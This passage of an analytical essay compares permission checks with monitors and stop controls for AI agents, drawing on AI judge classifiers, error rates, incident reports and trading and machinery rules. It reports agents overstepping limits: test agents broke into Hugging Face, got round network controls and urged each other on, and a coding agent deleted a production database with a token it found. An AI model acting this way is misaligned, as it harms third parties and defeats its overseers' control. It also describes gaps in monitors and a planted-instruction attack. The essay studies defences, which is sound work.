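The argument shows that one component can do both jobs, but the jobs could still be different. Tallam also draws a firm line at the fifth point. An action can be blocked locally before that point, but afterward the only remedy is rollback. Tallam concedes that some effects, such as a sent email, can't be rolled back, so the architecture requires explicit authorization for them in advance.

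The component also bases its decisions mostly on delegated authority. When a person delegates to one agent and that agent delegates to another, each agent may hold only permissions that its delegator held. In symbols, Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ, where Kᵢ is the set of permissions at step i of the chain. This stops an agent from gaining power by passing a task along.

Revocation is a weakness of this model. Tallam evaluates a delegation by what the delegator could grant at the time, even if the delegator has since lost that authority. If the finance manager loses signing authority on Tuesday, a delegation made on Monday could stay in effect until it expires, unless the component narrows it separately. Das's gateway is stricter because it checks whether anyone has since withdrawn the permission.

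Some of what Tallam presents as missing from existing tools has existed in theory since at least 2000. Tallam says today's policy engines judge each request separately, so they badly handle rules such as one that forbids an agent to send data outside the company after it has read confidential files. Schneider's first worked example in 2000 was a two-state monitor that enforces a similar rule by blocking any message after a file has been read.

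The evidence for the architecture is still limited. Tallam built only the core of the decision component, which took a few microseconds per decision, and did not test the whole system with a live agent. Tallam argues for the architecture's guarantees but does not formally prove them. One guarantee is that the component is present at every point where a violation could occur. This is the old requirement of complete mediation, and it is just as hard to meet here. Plan formation, the point Tallam considers most powerful, is where current agent software gives an outside component the least access.

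### AI judges in use

Google and Anthropic both offer blocking monitors in which an AI model checks each action before it runs. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes a preview feature on Google's Gemini platform. A language model outside the agent compares each proposed tool call with the company's plain-language rules and the user's request. If the call fails either test, the agent receives a denial message and the system logs the reasons.

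In Google's example, a finance team has a rule that unreleased results may go only to addresses inside the company. The judge lets the agent email the results to the controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. Then the agent reads a document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it and no policy allows it.

Both tests depend on whether somebody permitted the action, not on whether it is harmful, and the refusal to delete the drafts is a case of default deny. Google's judge therefore acts on the same basis as a permission check, but is less reliable than a deterministic one. Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run before enforcing them. Help Net Security gives no error rates. The judge also gets its facts from the conversation and the agent's instructions, so if a rule depends on the date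 of an earnings release, somebody has to put that date in the instructions.

Anthropic has published error rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how its programming agent, Claude Code, can work without asking the user to approve each command:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that change nothing, such as reading files. Edits inside the project also pass, because the user can review them later.
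2. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and it doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, which may contain planted instructions.
3. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags a command, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning step by step.
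5. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the program.

The last step combines the mechanisms neatly, since repeated refusals by the check are themselves a sign of trouble that triggers a stop.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Real oversteps missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
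|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from cases where the agent actually exceeded the user's authorization. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

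In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tries to overwrite the project's history. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the user's remark as permission. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the commands, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. These results are good evidence that harm and permission are separate judgments, and that an AI model can get one right and the other wrong.

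Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human approvers. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

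This supports NIST's concern about consent fatigue, but it doesn't show that people are poor approvers in general, because the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. In real use, people approve 97 percent of individual prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. A finance manager who sees a few large payments a week may be more like a user reviewing a plan.

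Deliberate attacks expose more gaps than ordinary use does. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded without auto mode, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of that result.

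BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions (81 percent) that went beyond the user's authority. This is much higher than Anthropic's 17 percent, but the rates aren't comparable because the stress test used constructed scenarios that varied how risky a task was and how much it could affect. BestHub's account is also second-hand. Still, the gap suggests that an AI judge's error rate depends heavily on the cases tested.

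Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even with the user's permission, because of the harm they could do. One example is sending a company's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### A detector that never errs

A detector that never makes a mistake and always acts before the point of effect would hold exactly the payments that a permission check holds. The bank, which sees only the orders that arrive, couldn't tell which of the two the company uses. On this view, the two mechanisms differ in quality rather than in kind, and better detectors will eventually erase the difference.

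The objection is right about the outcomes only if the detector never makes mistakes about permission. A detector that is infallible only about harm will pass a harmless payment that nobody approved and hold an approved one that would do damage, so its outcomes will differ from the check's.

Suppose the agent sends the same order on Monday and Tuesday, for the same sum, to the same account and with the same payment history, but the manager has approved only Monday's order. A detector that examines only the order and the history has to give the same result both times, so it is wrong on one of the days. Improving the detector can't fix this unless it also checks whether the manager has approved the order, in which case it is carrying out a permission check.

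Even a very good detector can't tell whether an action is permitted by examining the action alone. But authorization doesn't require a special kind of machine. An AI model that looks for the user's consent is deciding whether an action is permitted, even if it does so unreliably. A test for suspicious actions can also become a test of permission, as when a detector often flags large payments at night and the company then bans them.

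Even when a perfect detector and a permission check let the same payments through, they can differ in three other ways. One is the default, meaning what happens to payments when the mechanism breaks down. A permission check with default deny then blocks every payment, while a monitor that watches from the side lets them all through. This difference doesn't appear in the thought experiment, which assumes that the detector never fails. A company can choose the default for either mechanism, though. It can require a blocking monitor to clear every payment, and it can set a permission check to allow everything during an outage. Google's judge doesn't evaluate responses that the model streams piece by piece, so those responses apparently pass unchecked even when the judge is working normally.

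The recorded reasons also differ, especially for payments that go through. A permission check leaves a record of the manager's approval for an auditor to find, while a detector may leave only the absence of an alert, so the auditor would have to trust that the detector was perfect.

The last difference is who is responsible for the decision. The manager is responsible for a payment she approved, and whoever adopted the EUR 5,000 limit is responsible for the small payments it allows. If a detector finds nothing wrong with a payment, nobody has decided that the payment should be made. The company could fill this gap by declaring that any payment the detector passes is permitted, and people who switch on auto mode may seem to be doing the same.

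Anthropic doesn't treat the classifier's approval as permission. It counts the 17 percent as misses because the commands went beyond what the user had authorized. If passing the classifier were the same as having permission, the miss rate would be zero by definition. The same is true of deterministic checks. The early version of ScopeGate let through a payment of "not a number", but its approval didn't put the payment within the limit.

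## What each mechanism prevents and what it costs

A permission check can let a forbidden payment through, and a monitor can miss one or detect it too late. Both also block or delay some legitimate payments. A company choosing between them therefore has to consider how often each mistake happens and how much it costs.

### Ten thousand payments

The figures in this calculation are illustrative and do not describe any real product. An agent proposes 10,000 payments, of which 20 are forbidden.

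The permission check misses 5 percent of the 20 forbidden payments, so it blocks 19 and lets 1 through. It also mistakenly refuses 1 percent of the 9,980 good payments, perhaps because someone filed an approval under the wrong invoice number, which delays about 100 of them.

The monitor detects 16 of the 20 forbidden payments, or 80 percent. The analyst stops half of those 16 in time, so 12 of the 20 still take effect.

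| Forbidden payments, out of 20 | Check alone | Monitor alone | Both, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before taking effect | 19 | 8 | 19.4 |
| Noticed after taking effect | 0 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Never noticed | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

If the company puts the monitor after the check, one forbidden payment still passes the check, and the monitor has a 40 percent chance of stopping it before it takes effect. On average, 0.6 forbidden payments take effect.

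That average depends on the two mechanisms making unrelated mistakes. Suppose a fraudster gets an account number onto the company's supplier list. The check passes the payment because the account is on the list, and the monitor doesn't flag it because it uses the same list. The payment takes effect just as it would have without the monitor. A monitor that used different information, such as the bank's record of who owns the account, would add more protection.

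The monitor does worse in this comparison mostly because it is slow. If the analyst could act on every alert in time, only 4 forbidden payments would take effect. The check's 5 percent miss rate is also optimistic if an AI model runs the check, since Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of real oversteps.

### Recoverable money and costly delays

Suppose each forbidden payment costs the company EUR 1,000 unless it gets the money back. The monitor also raises 100 false alarms, each of which takes up EUR 5 of the analyst's time without delaying the payment. Let *d* be the cost of wrongly refusing one good payment, and *r* the share of the money that the company recovers from payments it notices late. The total costs in euros are:

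Check: 1,000 + 100*d*

Monitor: 4,000 + 8,000(1 − *r*) + 500

| Total cost in EUR | A wrong refusal costs EUR 10 | A wrong refusal costs EUR 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Monitor, if late-noticed money is gone | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Monitor, if all late-noticed money comes back | 4,500 | 4,500 |

The check is cheaper than the monitor until a wrong refusal costs EUR 115 if money from payments noticed late is lost for good, or EUR 35 if all of it is recovered. A wrong refusal can cost little or a lot: a packaging supplier may hardly mind waiting a day for payment, but refusing to pay for a refrigerated truck could spoil the load.

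Human approval adds to the cost of the check. If the finance manager spends 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 payments and her time costs EUR 30 an hour, she spends 83 hours and the company pays another EUR 2,500. In the cheapest case, this brings the cost of the check to EUR 4,500, the same as the cost of the monitor if the company recovers all the money it notices late. This also assumes she is still reading the requests properly by the end.

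Adding the monitor to an existing check costs about EUR 500 in false alarms. On average, it saves EUR 400 if none of the money flagged late can be recovered and EUR 800 if all of it can. On these figures, the monitor is worth adding only if the company can recover enough of that money.

False alarms cause much more disruption if the analyst responds with a broad stop. If the agent makes 50 payments an hour and each false alarm pauses it for an hour, 100 false alarms delay 5,000 payments. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 caused a similar problem. Perez explains that the US government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic finished restoring access 19 days later.

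The calculation has so far counted only forbidden payments, which favors the check. Suppose another 20 payments are harmful although the rules allow them, like the duplicate packaging invoices. The check passes all 20, so 21 harmful payments take effect, including the one forbidden payment that still gets through. If the monitor detects the allowed payments at the same rate as the forbidden ones, then with the monitor alone 24 of the 40 harmful payments take effect, but the analyst later finds 16 of those. A company that recovers everything it finds would lose the money from 21 payments with only the check and from 8 with only the monitor. With both, 12.6 harmful payments would take effect on average.

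Which mechanism a company needs more therefore depends partly on how well its rules cover the ways its agents can do harm. A company that has just started using agents probably doesn't know this yet.

### What 1,400 incidents show about stopping

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near-harms. Of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version, Perez used 80 to develop the questions and coded the other 1,400.

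Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read every incident without seeing each other's answers. They judged whether the AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez registered the rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole collection, and personally decided the hard cases.

Perez excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers accounted for 209 of the 241 stops, and technical cutoffs built into the system accounted for the other 32.

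In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, usually legal or institutional authority. In those cases, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the power to use it or require its use. Authority to halt a system is different from permission for what the system did.

| | Authority to stop was missing | Technology to stop was missing | Share missing authority |
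|---|---|---|---|
| **By kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The 30 cases in the last row are weak evidence that there is no technical means of stopping an agent that pays invoices, because 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. A company can usually stop such an agent by withdrawing its bank credentials.

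The coding is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80 percent of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, and in about 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez then rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, choosing difficult ones, and changed the coding of 5. Two models can evidently make the same mistake, as can a check and a monitor that read the same supplier list.

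Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing legal authority, reasoning that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. This choice affects the split between authority and technology, because a reader who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable screening would classify many of these cases under technology.

The 80 percent figure can't be used as the monitor's failure rate in the calculation, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported. Perez also didn't code whether anyone had permitted the action or whether a permission check would have blocked it. The study is good evidence that institutions often lack the power to stop harmful systems, but it doesn't show which of the two mechanisms works better.

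### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Between July 11 and 13, the agents taking the test broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. The next day, it connected this activity to Hugging Face and began containment. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

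OpenAI had authorized a test, but nobody had authorized an attack on another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning. Another agent paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. An agent has no authority to permit an attack on somebody else's servers, so the "GO" message only looked like an approval.

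OpenAI's earlier decisions to let its tests continue weren't permission for the attack either. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research environment. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. After a more serious alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cyber evaluations two days later.

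The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, which left plenty of time to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't understand how significant this was. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

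The account of those early decisions comes from OpenAI. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Access rules also failed when OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet and the agent then found a way around them. A fixed miss rate understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying new routes. If each route has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the controls, an agent that tries 20 has about a 64 percent chance of getting through.

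OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Forbidden attempts may therefore cluster where an agent is stuck, but the 10,000-payment calculation treats them as unrelated events.

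OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe. That may be true, but someone would still have had to act on the alarm. In June, the people who investigated an alarm let the run continue. The late response also led OpenAI to delay major training runs and lock away the model that had driven most of the intrusion.

### The PocketOS deletion

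PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a programming agent deleted its production database, the one its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the fullest account of what happened:

1. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
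3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It used the token to send one deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.
5. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume, along with the backups stored in it.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

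Railway had a permission check, and the deletion passed it. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the system carried out the request because it was authenticated. The token gave its holder access to everything in the account, so Railway's rules allowed the deletion even though nobody at PocketOS had approved it. The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing outside the model enforced those instructions.

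A token that could only change web domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane says that Railway offered no such limits and that every token had full power. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be restricted to a workspace or a project, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Neither restriction would have limited the token to one kind of operation, which is what Crane wants.

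A stop could hardly have helped, since by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds. Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the identity-security company Teleport, argues in TechInformed that a properly governed agent leaves "nothing to kill". But the deletion had passed a permission check, so the case supports narrow permissions more than it supports simply having a check.

A delay before the deletion became final would also have worked. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when a customer deleted them through its website, but erased them immediately when the command came from a program. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If the 48-hour rule had covered both routes, Railway would have had almost two days left to reverse the deletion.

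Railway had reason to know about the gap because a customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS incident, announced a 48-hour recovery window for both routes.

Even with this remedy, a rental company might be unable to find its bookings until somebody restores the database, and a waiting period cannot undo the leak if an agent has sent customer records to a stranger. Narrow permissions protect better in such cases.

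Railway eventually recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says the customer got all of it back. More than 30 hours after the deletion, however, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible. The *r* in the calculation would have been high, but PocketOS couldn't have counted on that when it decided how to protect its database.

### Permitted and still harmful

Crane would have refused the deletion if anyone had asked him. A permission check is less useful when the people in charge have already approved what a machine is doing.

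In 2016, a security robot patrolling a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child, who suffered a scrape and minor bruising. The robot then continued its patrol. A check on whether the robot was allowed to patrol there would have approved it, because the mall was using it for that purpose. To prevent the injury, the robot had to recognize a person in its path and stop. Perez coded the case as one in which the necessary hazard detection didn't yet exist. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, which was too late to prevent this injury but protected other children.

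Courts can also give permission. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It only advises judges, so it isn't an agent, but it shows how a permitted use can do harm for years. Perez reports that people had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew and challenged it in court. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in sentencing, subject to cautionary limits.

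A check on whether judges were allowed to consult COMPAS would have passed every use within those limits. Comparing its predictions with what defendants later did could reveal the errors, and people did find them. Perez attributes the program's continued use to the lack of any institution set up to review, suspend or withdraw it.

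## How machinery and trading rules separate the two

Factories and stock exchanges used fast automated systems long before companies gave AI agents bank credentials. The rules in both fields require safeguards that act before something goes wrong, as well as ways to stop problems once they start.

### A press with a gate and a red button

Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires most machines to have an emergency stop. Under section 1.2.4.3 of the annex, emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, sets the same limit.

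A metal press shows why. A worker lays a sheet under a heavy ram, and the ram comes down and shapes it. A movable gate stands between the worker and the ram, with a switch called an interlock that senses whether the gate is closed. Section 1.4.2.2 sets four requirements for such a gate:

- The press can't start until the gate is closed.
- If the gate opens while the press is running, the interlock gives a stop command.
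- If a worker could reach the ram before it comes to rest, a lock holds the gate shut until the danger has passed.
- If part of the interlock is missing or broken, the press doesn't start, or it stops.

The gate keeps hands away from the ram. The red button is for accidents that happen anyway, such as when someone has removed a side panel and a worker's sleeve gets caught. If the ram comes down in a quarter of a second and a colleague needs a full second to hit the button, the button comes too late to prevent the injury, but it prevents a second stroke. Where necessary, it must also trigger or allow protective movements, such as raising the ram.

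The regulation doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where it wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't halt them any sooner. There is no matching exception for the danger of touching moving parts. Under section 1.3.7, the manufacturer must design that danger out or fit guards or protective devices, so an emergency stop can never be the only protection against it.

Releasing the button doesn't restart the press. Under section 1.2.3, someone has to deliberately operate a start control, unless the machine runs in automatic mode and can restart without danger. Similarly, lifting a pause on a payment agent doesn't approve the payments in its queue.

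The regulation separates prevention from emergency stopping, but it doesn't require separate devices. The interlocked gate can keep the press from starting and can also stop it once it is running. The gate works like Park and Sandhu's usage control, in which a system interrupts an action once a condition for it no longer holds. Unlike the gate, the red button depends on somebody noticing the danger.

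The gate is a weaker parallel for permission because it blocks the factory's owner as well as a trespasser. It acts before any harm occurs, but it responds to danger regardless of who has approved what, so it is closer to a blocking monitor than to a permission check. Advocates of permission systems can therefore cite machine guarding to show that prevention should come before stopping, but not that prevention must take the form of authorization.

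Other parts of Annex III are closer to pre-execution authorization. Section 1.2.5 lets a manufacturer restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator. Under Section 1.2.1, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behavior and some autonomy must not let it act beyond a "defined task and movement space". A robot arm, for example, may not reach past its boundary even when nobody is there.

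The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that required manufacturers to follow both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, and apply by August 2, 2028. The amendments did not change the wording on emergency stops.

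### Controls before, during and after a trade

In algorithmic trading, software sends orders to a stock exchange or another trading venue. The EU's rules for firms that do this are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), whose introduction explains that different types of risk need different types of control. The regulation gives each control its own article:

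| Article | What the firm must do | When the control acts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | Have a designated person authorize the algorithm, and set limits on its orders and positions | Before the algorithm goes live |
| 15 | Block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume | Before an order enters the market |
| 16 | Watch for disorderly trading, with alerts within five seconds | During trading |
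| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once ("kill functionality") | After an order goes out, but before anyone trades on it |
| 17 | Track exposure, reconcile records, and adjust or shut down the algorithm if necessary | Continuously, using completed trades and outstanding orders |

A person authorizes the algorithm once and the firm sets its limits, which together amount to a standing permission. Software then tests every order against the limits, but nobody has to approve each one. The trading rules are therefore a good precedent for checking each of an agent's payments automatically, but not for asking the finance manager about each one.

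Article 15(6) lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorize it.

The kill functionality cancels orders whether or not they were permitted, so a firm in trouble may cancel thousands of orders that complied with every limit. It can't reverse a completed trade. Article 12 requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so the firm can cancel one algorithm's orders without affecting the rest. Under Article 14(3), the firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. An AI agent's operator similarly needs a safe state for stopping the agent.

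The United States relies more heavily on checks before an order reaches the exchange. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, introduced the Market Access Rule for brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look erroneous because of their price, their size or signs of duplication.

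The rule also requires brokers to give access only to people they have approved in advance, and to send surveillance staff an immediate report of each completed trade. It contains no equivalent of the EU's kill functionality. Brokers must keep the controls under their "direct and exclusive control", except that they may assign some regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker.

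### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened:

1. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work.
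2. The eighth server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated it.
3. The old code had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the code.
4. On August 1, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with the flag set. The old code woke up and kept sending orders, whether or not it had already filled them.
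5. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. That is almost 19,000 trades for each customer order.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other stock. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

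The SEC mainly faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before orders left for the market. Knight had earlier controls against erroneous orders, but the router created the bad orders after the customers' orders had passed those controls. Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee for AI agents fails in the same way if a system checks an agent's plan but another program later turns the plan into payments.

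One control the SEC suggested was comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This would effectively have been a permission check, because a customer's order authorizes Knight to trade a certain number of shares, and any trades the router makes beyond that number are unauthorized.

The other missing control concerned risk. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion. An enforced capital threshold would have halted the router regardless of what customers had authorized.

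Detection failed as well. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the router and an error involving the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw in a monitoring tool that the positions were growing, but the tool didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy.

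Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

A quick stop would have prevented most of the damage at Knight, a case people often cite to show why a check has to come first. If the trades came at an even rate, the router made about 1,500 a second. An alert within five seconds, the standard the EU later set, would have come after about 7,400 trades. If somebody had then disconnected the router within a minute, Knight would have made about 96,000 trades, roughly 2 percent of the actual 4 million. A check at the exit could have blocked the excess orders from the start.

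The EU's kill functionality wouldn't have been enough, because Knight's losses came from completed trades. If Knight had canceled its open orders but left the router running, the router would have sent new ones.

Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification that the Market Access Rule requires, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC didn't accept this as certification that the controls met the rule. A company that certifies only that its agents have a kill switch leaves a similar gap, because it hasn't certified that the switch, or any permission check, works properly.

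### Where the comparison with AI agents weakens

The trading rules sort controls mostly by when they act, and a single article can contain tests of both permission and risk. Article 15(5) of the EU regulation requires a firm to block a trader's order if it knows the trader lacks permission to trade that instrument. It also requires the firm to block orders that threaten its own risk thresholds, even if the trader is authorized. Article 15(1) requires limits that stop orders of "uncommonly large" value or size, a test similar to that of a monitor that flags a supplier payment because the sum is unusual.

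Stopping and permission overlap in Article 15(3). After an algorithm has applied its strategy a set number of times, the system automatically disables it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring can also support the permission rules, since real-time alerts should catch breaches of the pre-trade limits, according to the regulation's introduction.

These laws support requiring both early checks and later intervention, but not the view that everything before the point of effect is authorization and everything after it is detection. For example, the American rule's test for duplicate orders acts before an order goes out, but it checks for signs of error, like the detector for repeated packaging invoices.

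Order limits are also easier to check than many limits on AI agents, because a computer can compare price and size with a threshold almost instantly. Checking whether a gate is closed is just as easy. But suppose the company lets its agent buy "whatever the warehouse needs", and the agent orders EUR 4,250 of packaging. The sum is within the limit, but no number in the order shows whether the warehouse needs the boxes. Checking that would require stock levels and sales forecasts, or a person's judgment, and two competent people might disagree.

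An AI judge can attempt this sort of question, but it is prone to the errors that Anthropic measured in its classifier. The company can also replace part of the question with a fact it can look up, as it did when it required a recorded delivery before paying for packaging. Like the comparison Knight lacked, that rule checks what goes out against a record of what should have prompted it, but it doesn't establish that the company needed the boxes.

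A broker also has fewer routes to control than the operator of an AI agent with a web browser. The broker's orders reach an exchange through known connections, and when an EU firm lets a client use its market access, Article 20 requires every order from that client to pass through the firm's own pre-trade controls.

Even simple numeric checks go wrong. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms left certain types of order out of their price controls, set unreasonable capital thresholds, or relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. Some controls are "soft blocks", which a trader can release. In later guidance, FINRA recommends training traders on when to release them, and reviewing the automated controls that reverse temporary increases in credit limits.

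## What the EU AI Act requires before an action and after a problem is found

The EU's trading rules cover each control in a separate article and specify when it operates. The EU AI Act first sorts AI systems by how dangerous their uses are, and readers sometimes mistake these risk categories for types of safeguard.

### Risk categories and safeguards

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four categories of AI use. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. It sets strict conditions for high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Companies that offer chatbots and people who make deepfakes must disclose that AI is involved. The vast majority of AI applications fall into the last category, for which the Act requires almost nothing.

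The Act's categories show how strictly it regulates a use, but not whether a safeguard acts before or after something goes wrong. A single ban can require both prevention and later correction. In 2026, for example, the EU added a ban on realistic AI-generated intimate images of identifiable people who haven't consented. Under the wording given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if a system could foreseeably produce such images, a company may market it only with reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent them and correct any misuse people observe or report. The European Parliament and Council list filters, refusal training and ways for people to report abuse among the possible safeguards.

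The agent that pays the packaging supplier probably belongs in the lowest category, because none of the high-risk areas that Teichmann lists covers paying invoices. If so, the high-risk rules would not require the company to give it a permission check or a stop button. The high-risk rules would, however, cover a second agent that reads job applications and emails rejections to applicants it classifies as unsuitable, because recruitment is a high-risk area.

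### Approving a product

Teichmann calls the Act's requirements "ex ante" (beforehand) controls. Most of them apply before a company sells a system or first uses it, rather than before each action the system takes.

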